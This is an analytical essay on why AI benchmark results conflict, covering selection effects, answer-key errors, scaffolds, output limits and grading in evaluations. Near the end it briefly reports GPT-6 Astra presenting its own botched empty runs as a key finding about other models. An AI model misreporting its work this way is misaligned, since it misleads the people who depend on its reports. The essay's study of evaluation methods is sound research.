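The critics are right that outcome consistency adds little information when accuracy is very high, but it can add a lot when accuracy is lower. Across a set of tasks with average accuracy a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy it must be at least 0.96, while at 70% it can be anywhere between 0.16 and 1. The Brier score, the only predictability metric in the overall score, is tied to accuracy even more closely. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy.

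A more awkward problem is that outcome consistency can fall when a model improves. A task that an agent always fails scores 1. If a better agent solves it half the time, the score drops to 0, though probably no user is worse off. The score returns to 1 only when the agent never fails. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models are less consistent because they know more ways to solve a task. They may be right, but a small model could also get a high score by failing the hard tasks every time. The same effect could explain some of the flat trend on GAIA, where newer models may now sometimes solve questions that older models never solved. Pass^k doesn't have this flaw, because a higher success rate on a task never lowers it.

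Rabanser and colleagues reply that whether variation is harmless depends on the use. A company that has to audit its agent's decisions will want it to take the same steps each time, and one with a fixed budget will want steady costs. For open-ended creative work, they suggest leaving the metrics on the agent's steps out of the average. They also admit that their choice of metrics is subjective, and that choice affects the headline number. An agent that succeeds at every task on every run, but scores 0.6 for the similarity of its steps and 0.7 for the steadiness of its costs, would get a consistency score of only 0.77.

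## Do the two sides test the same models on the same tasks?

The two sides often test different models on different tasks. Groups like METR usually test the newest models, while many academic researchers test older, less capable ones. Some testers collect questions that models get wrong, and others collect tasks that a computer can grade. These choices can lead two groups toward opposite conclusions.

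### How far behind are the models in published studies?

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the delay. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, for work on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. They kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law and education, and reported a numerical result. An AI model sorted the papers, and two people labelled a sample to check its accuracy.

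To compare models, they used Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmark results into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper,

gap = index of the best model available on the test date − index of the best model tested

Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later.

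The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the typical paper was about ten months behind. But among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a usable score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or a little over three months.

The assumed dates may explain much of that difference. The overall median falls to 3.83 points if researchers ran their tests a year before publication, and rises to 14.84 if they ran them on the day of publication. The papers with stated dates may also be unusual, since medical researchers gave a date far more often than coding researchers. The lag appears under every assumption that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, but its size is uncertain.

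The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, because the tested models improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best ones. In the first quarter of 2026, the strongest model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because many authors wrote only "ChatGPT", which the main analysis counted as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

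Readers often can't tell how the researchers ran the model either. In papers on models with a reasoning mode, researchers reported whether it was on in 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts included a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, and this became more common over time. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, and conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper could then report that AI fails at it.

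Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. If nine separate handicaps each left a model with 90% of its performance, together they would leave it with 39% (0.9⁹). Real handicaps overlap and can partly compensate for one another, so this is only an illustration.

Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A newer model may fail in the same way as an older one, but finding out requires rerunning the test, which they didn't do.

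The audit found no sign that pessimistic researchers used older models than optimistic ones, so the lag doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. After adjusting for field, year and journal, papers with negative conclusions tested models 0.29 points closer to the best available than papers with positive conclusions, a difference small enough to be chance. So an encouraging result from an academic paper is about as likely to be out of date as a discouraging one. The lag also can't explain the failures in Humanity's First Exam, because Kelly and colleagues tested the latest models.

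### What happens when testers keep only the failures?

Two testers can use the same model and still get very different scores if one of them selects the questions by whether the model fails. Suppose a model faces a pool of 10,000 questions. It answers 9,500 of them correctly 99.9% of the time and the other 500 correctly 60% of the time, so its average is 97.9%. A tester gives it four tries at every question and keeps only those it got wrong at least once:

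easy questions kept = 9,500 × (1 − 0.999⁴) ≈ 38

hard questions kept = 500 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 435

The same model averages about 63% on fresh attempts at these 473 questions. If the tester reused the original four tries, the average would be about 56%, because every kept question has at least one failure among those tries.

The 63% is accurate for those questions, but it is misleading if someone takes it for the success rate on ordinary questions, which is still 97.9%. The tester can prevent this mistake by publishing the size of the original pool, so that readers know the model answered more than 95% of the questions correctly on all four tries.

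Selection can also distort comparisons between models. A second model that is equally good overall, but weak on unrelated questions, would still average about 98% on the 473 questions, so the two would appear to be 35 points apart. Humanity's First Exam reduces this problem by using the failures of five models instead of one.

### The exam that models were supposed to fail

Elicitors use Humanity's Last Exam to measure how much models can do, but its organizers chose questions that leading models did badly on. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the exam's paper published in *Nature*, reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and that the organizers tried each one on several leading models. They rejected questions the models could answer. A multiple-choice question passed this test only if the models did worse on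 average than random guessing.

The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Roughly four in five attempts therefore failed, although contributors could revise a question and try again. Expert reviewers narrowed the 13,000 questions to 6,000 candidates, from which the organizers took the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

The first published scores were very low, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for OpenAI's o1. The *Nature* paper says this was "partially by design". It attributes the few correct answers to chance variation between attempts, and warns against treating small rises near zero as progress. The questions are hard for people too, and one asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. But the organizers had thrown out the questions GPT-4o could answer, so its 2.7% score doesn't show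 what share of expert questions in general it would get right.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 got 25.3%, and by January 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a model card summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2.

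Safeguards can also affect these scores. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which that earlier model scored 53% and refused 9% of the questions. If the testers counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the model correctly answered about 58% of the questions it attempted.

Some of the early rise in scores could have come without any improvement in the models, because new models don't have exactly the same weak spots as the ones the organizers used for filtering. This effect was probably small, since Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam and still scored only 7.8%. The later rise from GPT-5's 25.3% to Mythos Preview's 56.8% is harder to attribute to the filter, because both models came out after the organizers had chosen the questions.

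Leaked answers are another possible explanation. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with tools, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for looked-up answers. These precautions don't catch answers that a model learned in training. The private questions can help detect those, because a model that memorized the public answers should do worse on the private set.

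The preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* described the exam as the final benchmark of its kind, but the abstract in *Nature* does not. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations and uses a newer version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index.

SimpleBench's makers have also had to revise their claims. The benchmark has more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, designed so that ordinary people would outperform models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, which the website once said beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. The makers have since crossed out that claim, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the heading about human reasoning and frontier models. The human average was also only a rough target because so few people took the test.

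### Broken questions look like hard ones

If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. Selecting questions that models fail therefore tends to keep faulty ones. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts to stump the models involved a wrong official answer. Nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass the filter, leaving the reviewers to catch them, and they would make up more than a quarter of the 13,000 questions the reviewers received.

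Many errors apparently remained in Humanity's Last Exam. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public questions with outside experts. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or official answer had been wrong.

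Some of the questions outside the 668 may be correct, since Zhai and colleagues classed a question as unsettled if, for example, it needed expertise they didn't have. They also relied partly on models' own answers as evidence, which may have made them more likely to notice errors that counted against the models. Still, some of the apparent gap between AI and human experts came from errors in the answer key.

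### Choosing tasks that suit the models

The choice of questions in Humanity's Last Exam can also make models look more capable than they are. Its organizers banned open-ended questions and kept answers short so that a computer could mark them. This makes scoring cheap and consistent, but it leaves out much of what experts do. According to the *Nature* paper, even a high score wouldn't by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

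Suppose 60% of the tasks in a job have checkable answers and an agent succeeds at 90% of them, while the other 40% require judgement and it succeeds at 40% of those. The agent would score 90% on a benchmark of the checkable tasks, but it would succeed at 70% of the tasks in the whole job.

Hong avoided this kind of selection by testing models on Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard for employees, which fits the idea that benchmarks favour what models are good at, though a demanding standard could also explain the result.

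Benchmark designers also usually provide complete files, working accounts and stable tools, so that every model faces the same test. Real work has more obstacles. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time in a clean setting, and three independent obstacles at work each stop it 10% of the time, its success rate falls to about 66%. An elicitor may be right to remove the obstacles when measuring ability, but an employer whose work includes them needs the lower figure.

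Some designers choose fields according to where they expect models to be useful. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. The researchers deliberately left out government and real estate, arguing that people who want to track the strongest models should look where those models will matter most. That is reasonable for their purpose, but readers could infer little from a high average on GDPx about how well the same models could do the work of a town council.

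Published demonstrations are even more selective. Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable completed a Pokémon game using vision alone, while earlier Claude models needed a complex scaffold. It also reports that Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.

But a list of successes doesn't give a success rate. If a company tries 20 ambitious projects and each has a 20% chance of working, it can expect about four successes and has a 99% chance of at least one. A launch page showing those four successes would look the same if the company had tried only four projects. Readers need to know how many projects the company tried and how it chose them.

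### Who benefits from which result?

Prizes give some people a reason to choose tasks that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, plus co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question was accepted. Google's contest for Humanity's First Exam, which Rojas describes as a three-week hackathon, also pays people to find tasks that models fail. These incentives don't make the failures any less real, since other people can run the same questions again.

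Motives are harder to establish. Companies presumably like high scores on coding and science because customers and investors notice them. But a high score on a test of whether a model could help build a weapon might delay a release, so the same company could benefit from weak elicitation. Google's exam is hard to explain by self-interest alone, because an OpenAI model came first.

Safety organizations may attract more attention and funding when AI looks dangerous, but those that test unreleased models also depend on AI companies for access. These pressures could push their reports in opposite directions. Showing that either pressure changes the results would require evidence from the reports themselves, such as a comparison between groups with different funding.

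Academics may find it easier to publish a surprising failure, and older models may be all they can afford. Gringras and Salahshoor mention cost, access and publication delays as possible reasons for the lag, but didn't test any of them. Their comparison of positive and negative papers is some evidence against the suspicion that researchers choose old models to make AI look bad. It isn't decisive, because the AI model that labeled conclusions as positive or negative fell slightly short of the accuracy standard they had set in advance. They also didn't adjust for whether each paper's authors worked at universities or companies.

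The University of Sydney's article argues that developers are preparing their models specifically for the exam, so higher scores show only that the models have improved at that kind of question. That may be partly true, but the article's only evidence is the rise in scores, which real progress would also produce. The article ran under the headline "AI is failing" after the top score had risen from 8% to 38.3% in about a year.

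Journalists can also make a model look much worse by reporting a strict measure as if it were the ordinary failure rate. A subheading in Faisal's article on Humanity's First Exam says even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". That is how often GPT-6.2 Astra fails when it must answer correctly 16 times in a row, but it fails only 2.2% of the time on a single attempt. We can't tell from these two articles how common such framing is, or whether stories about AI's successes exaggerate as often.

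## How much changes when only the format, the limits or the grader changes?

To find out how much of a disagreement comes from the test itself, researchers have to keep the model and the tasks fixed and change one part of the test, such as the answer format or the grader. If the score then changes by more than chance would explain, the change to the test is responsible. In practice, two or three things often change together, which makes some of these experiments much less informative than others.

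### Multiple choice or free answers?

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. The main study scored 60,112 answers from six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Its four benchmarks test for social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expressed), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench).

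The figures on format come from a smaller experiment in which five of the models answered 220 questions in both forms. The experiment also included MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and ten factual questions about AI. A higher score means a safer or more accurate model.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
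| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led the multiple-choice version with 57%, compared with 42% for Opus 4.6. In the open-ended version, Opus 4.6 got 75% and GPT-5.2 got 60%.

One possible reason is that a list of options shows the model the flattering answer. On MMLU, the list contains the correct answer, so the model only has to recognize it. Gringras didn't test either explanation, but did find another cause for part of the MMLU gap. Three of the 50 questions referred to the missing options, and excluding those questions reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered directly.

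A bigger problem is that the scoring changed along with the format. A program read off the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judged the open-ended answers. A lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores even if the models behaved identically. An AI audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient judgements, but that does little to rule out leniency as a cause of the 20-point gap on sycophancy. Gringras acknowledges that having people re-mark the answers blind would be a stronger check. Because both versions used the same models and questions, differences between models can't explain the gaps in scores, but the gaps could come from the format, the grader or both.

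### How a scaffold lost the answer options

In the main study, Gringras compared direct questions with three scaffolds. The average safety score was 75.9% with direct questions. It fell by 0.8 points with ReAct, and by the same amount with a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer. It fell by 7.3 points with map-reduce, in which the model breaks a question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model answer them, and a final call combines the results.

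At least part of that loss came from a fault in the procedure. When the model wrote the sub-questions, it nearly always left out the answer options. Gringras checked 150 runs and found options in half of the original questions, but in only 0 of 150 first sub-questions, 3 of 148 second ones and 5 of 125 third ones. In the final call, the model still had the options, but it had to choose among them using sub-question answers written without them.

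Putting the options back for 200 questions recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, between 40% and 66% for three other models, and none for Llama 4. The repaired prompts also told the model to consider the options, so this test changed two things at once. Still, an evaluator who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that breaking up a task makes models more biased and less truthful. A company that uses this scaffold would get the lower scores on these benchmarks whatever the cause.

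Across the whole study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5%. The benchmark effect is unsurprising, since the benchmarks test different things and define a safe answer differently. The scaffold figure understates how much scaffolds matter, because each result is a pass or a fail and most of the variation is between individual questions. The four setups had average scores of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. These differences would account for only about 0.4% of the variation, even though one scaffold lowers the average score by 7 points.

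Averages also hide opposite effects. Under map-reduce, the sycophancy score fell by 16.8 points for Opus and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4. Models could answer most of these questions without outside tools, unlike the questions in GAIA, where Starace found gaps of up to 28 points between scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

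### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models break down completely once problems get hard enough. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and others on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

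The models had to solve puzzles by writing out every move without tools. On easy puzzles they did about as well or better with their reasoning mode off, and on medium ones reasoning helped. On hard ones accuracy fell to zero with or without it. Near that level of difficulty the models also began to reason less, although they had used only part of their 64,000-token limit. Giving them the solution method, so that they only had to follow it, made no real difference. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle, yet failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems beyond a certain complexity.

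Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test itself had caused these failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the models could write. In someone else's replication, a model had explained that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so the models had scored zero for failing to do the impossible. And when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution, several models handled 15 disks with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though in too few trials for a precise figure. (Claude Opus wrote most of the reply.)

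Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. The argument about length is weaker because, as Lawsen acknowledged, most models failed before nine disks. Listing the 255 moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance. Lawsen suggested that the models misjudge their own limits and stop early. The program test changes the task. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online, so writing one shows that a model can reproduce the method, but not that it can carry out 255 moves without a mistake.

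In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusions. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the model could run out of space. River Crossing scores mostly collapsed from three pairs on, even though those puzzles have solutions. To check whether unlucky sampling caused the failures, they ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It failed at eight disks, which it had solved 18% of the time with normal sampling. They defended the ban on tools by comparing the test to a maths exam, where the teacher knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands.

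Scores can fall sharply without a sudden loss of ability, because small error rates compound. If a model has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right, it will finish the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that one mistake in 1,000 would be excellent on an ordinary benchmark but makes failure inevitable on a task with many thousands of steps.

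### What later tests settled

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It did far better on solvable River Crossing puzzles, managing as many as 100 pairs with a four-person boat. The hardest version was much smaller, with five pairs and a three-person boat, and has very few solutions. Apple hadn't tested this model, so its success on River Crossing may reflect a better model as well as better puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) returned to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models for Hanoi, and none of their answers reached the length limit.

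By November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* had shown how to get a model through a Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves. The method asks the model for one move at a time and chooses each move by a vote among repeated answers. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, explain why this works on Hanoi but not on the checkers puzzle. They gave models the solution method and asked for one move per call. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most about 8% on any individual move, so voting could remove the mistakes. On the checkers puzzle, most moves were easy, but the model got a few wrong more than half the time, so voting confirmed the wrong move.

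To fix this, they had the model write out the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed, so that it could correct a move that led to trouble later. With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 never succeeded with single-move voting and succeeded in all 50 runs with the lookahead. The model and the puzzle stayed the same, so the procedure accounts for the whole difference.

Most of the factual dispute is therefore over. Models failed River Crossing from six pairs up because those puzzles were impossible. The length limit did not cause the Hanoi failures at eight disks. The models of 2025 were bad at carrying out long procedures in one go. Newer models have improved on at least some of these puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate on River Crossing at levels where other models collapsed.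 As with the letter puzzles, the remaining question is one of definition, here whether carrying out the steps counts as part of reasoning.

Output limits still produce failures in late 2026. In *Darmok* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon attempted championship cryptic crosswords 21 times. It made no mistakes in the 15 runs it finished and hit its limit of 32,768 tokens in the other six, so a tester could report 100% of finished runs or 71% of all runs. The lower figure isn't just an artefact of the limit, because the model kept returning to the same one or two clues and might not have finished with more tokens. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of 50 very hard Sudoku puzzles and ran out of tokens on 14 of the other 23. Running the same puzzles again with a higher limit would show how much the limit lowers the score.

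Testers may not know how long a model's answers can be. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and found that some companies cut answers off well short of the advertised limit. It also cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model's τ-bench scores differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to it.

### Errors in the answer key

Errors in an answer key, like those in Humanity's Last Exam, can hide a model's real mistakes as well as create apparent ones. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found both when they cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* Other researchers considered many of these benchmarks solved. The team examined by hand every question that at least one of several models got wrong, then corrected wrong answers and removed bad questions, such as a maths problem that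 mentioned ten cattle stalls and later twenty.

On eight of the 14 benchmarks where the results could be compared, at least three-quarters of the models' apparent mistakes disappeared. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the average fell from 18.8 mistakes per model to 4.3. But on high-school maths questions from MMLU, it fell only from 20.5 to 19.5, so most of those mistakes were real.

The bad labels had also hidden model failures. When a model scored 95% on an old benchmark, people tended to blame the remaining 5% on the labels and move on to harder tests. After the clean-up, every model still made some mistakes. In one question, stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and most models answered that "it" meant the pen. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the examples are weak evidence about current ones.

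This comparison isolates the effect of the answer key fairly well, but the search for errors was one-sided because it started from answers marked wrong. When every model gave the same wrong answer as the key, nobody checked the question. An audit like this will mostly find errors whose correction raises the scores.

Tests of current models on much harder questions have the same problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists re-examine answers marked wrong on six benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, 148 of the 152 cases they audited were errors in the grading or the question. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, an equal quantity.

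The physicists' cleanest comparison used a benchmark of condensed-matter physics. They kept the grader and 49 of the 50 questions, repairing 29 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose from 47% to 79%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The average number of correct answers hardly changed, from about 96 to about 91, so the rise came almost entirely from dropping questions. That is fair if the questions were broken, but here the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so broken questions that it got "right" stayed in.

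Image benchmarks have bad labels too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the five most accurate models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, each made 42% to 48% of their mistakes on images flagged as mislabelled.

### Automatic tests or human reviewers?

In a March 2026 study, METR took code that AI agents had already written and changed only the grader. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes meant to fix real issues from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

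After an adjustment for noise, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests. Averaged over five models, the maintainers' pass rate was 24 percentage points lower than the tests'.

The adjustment accounts for the partly subjective nature of reviewing. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Without this step, the gap would be 35 points. Because the 68% comes from only 47 changes, the true figure could be from about 55% to 81%, which would turn the same raw 34% into 62% or 42%, respectively. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

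METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas a human developer would usually revise the code and resubmit it. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored a project's conventions, which better prompts might fix. Others broke existing code or didn't solve the problem. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. In an earlier pilot, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 changes that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge.

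Since both graders marked the same code, the March study isolates the effect of the grader better than most. But the graders checked different things. Tests check whether code does what the test writers thought to test, while maintainers also care whether they can read and change it later.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject working code because it doesn't match details the prompt never mentioned, and others accept incomplete work. The top score has reached 80.3%, so the model that got it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and adding 30 points to its score would overcorrect for them.

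The choice of grader also affects the results of safety tests. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four out of five exploratory findings.

### How large the effects are

The studies in the table used different models and tasks, so their effects don't add up to a total.

| Change in the test | Effect on the score | Measured size | What else changed |
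|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions instead of multiple choice (Gringras) | Up on three safety benchmarks, down on MMLU | +5 to +20 points; −9 on MMLU | The grader |
| A scaffold that drops the answer options (Gringras) | Down on average | −7 points; from −17 to +19 for single models on sycophancy | The wording and number of prompts |
| A different scaffold on SWE-bench Verified (Epoch AI) | Either way | Up to 11 or 15 points, depending on the model | Tools and prompts |
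| Eight-move lookahead instead of single-move votes (Pushkin and Abbé) | Up | From 0% to 100% for GPT-5.2 on one puzzle | The amount of computation |
| Counting runs that hit the output limit as failures (*Darmok*) | Down | From 100% to 71% | Nothing, but a higher limit might not have helped |
| Correcting the answer key and removing bad questions (Vendrow and colleagues) | Mostly up | At least 75% fewer mistakes on 8 of 14 benchmarks | The set of questions |
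| Repairing physics questions and answers (Ansari and colleagues) | Up | From 61% to 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol | One question removed |
| Maintainers instead of automatic tests (METR) | Down | −24 points, or −35 without the noise adjustment | The standard for good code |

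## Which weaknesses remain after strong elicitation?

Better scaffolds, higher limits and corrected answer keys remove many apparent failures, but not all. The following signs suggest that a failure comes from the model rather than the test.

| Sign | How to check it | What it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The failure recurs on every attempt | Run the same task many times | Bad luck in sampling |
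| It survives a change of scaffold | Try other tools, instructions and procedures | A poor setup |
| More reasoning helps little | Let the model write much more before it answers | Too little computation |
| It persists after fine-tuning | Train on good examples, then test on new problems | An ability that the model has but doesn't use |
| It appears under a fair grader | Have people who know the work mark it, and mark human work the same way | Wrong or overly strict marking |

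No single sign is conclusive. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail 20 times in a row 12% of the time, and it takes 29 straight failures to rule out a success rate that high with 95% confidence. Testers also rarely check every sign. On the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam, longer reasoning helped little, which is the third sign, but the exam banned tools, so the second sign was not tested.

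The signs are hardest to check on tasks where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. Keeping the best of many attempts requires someone who can recognize it, and reinforcement learning requires a way to grade attempts. An evaluator trying to get good judgement out of a model therefore has weaker methods than one trying to get a working program, so failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

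### Judgement without quick feedback

Kinniment and colleagues found that the latest models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, where a computer can measure success. METR also gave models work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

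A programmer can run a test suite in seconds. Someone who designs an evaluation may not learn whether the idea was good until colleagues have built it, run it on several models and checked whether the results add anything new. Someone who makes a philosophical argument may never find out for certain whether it is right.

The lack of a verdict also makes it hard to grade models fairly. Suppose experts who compare two arguments each pick the better one 85% of the time, independently. Two experts will then agree only about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and even a perfect judge would agree with any one of them just 85% of the time. A model's score means little until the tester compares it with people's scores on the same task, as METR did for the philosophical arguments. For the evaluation designs, the tester would need to know how often METR's researchers judge one another's proposals useful,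 because experts reject many human ideas too.

Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of no useful designs. Perhaps the bar is competence, and a design can be competent without being useful to METR.

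The failure recurred across designs, and the graders did this work professionally. Newsroom America mentions no attempt to remove the failure with another scaffold, more reasoning or fine-tuning. The improvement in a year suggests that later models can acquire at least some of what is missing.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar pattern in political science. They compared models' research proposals with the published work of one leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Most political scientists wouldn't pick better questions than a leader of their field either, but the study designs were compared with the same scholar's work, so the difference between the two results is still informative. A model can check a study design for known faults, such as a missing comparison group,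 but there is no similar checklist for whether a question is worth asking.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI grades models on each task using a rubric that lists what it would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. The tasks fall into five categories and include designing graphics and planning research projects.

In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. In a second round with six models, which Hong published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and no model met the full standard on any task.

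A model can average 82% on rubric items and still finish no tasks, because finishing a task requires meeting every item. If a rubric has ten items and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, the figure is about 1%. In practice, the items aren't independent or equally hard. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

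Two of the faults from October show that work can be mostly right and still unusable. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one.

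In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did.

Some of these faults look easier to remove than others. METR's elicitation guidelines would probably class relying on first attempts as a spurious failure, because the error always goes in the same direction and an instruction to write and compare three drafts might fix it. A scaffold could also flag empty runs. Writing an instruction that gets a model to pick out its most important result is much harder. A model's preference for its own work is also a problem for elicitation, because writing three drafts doesn't help if the model can't pick the best one.

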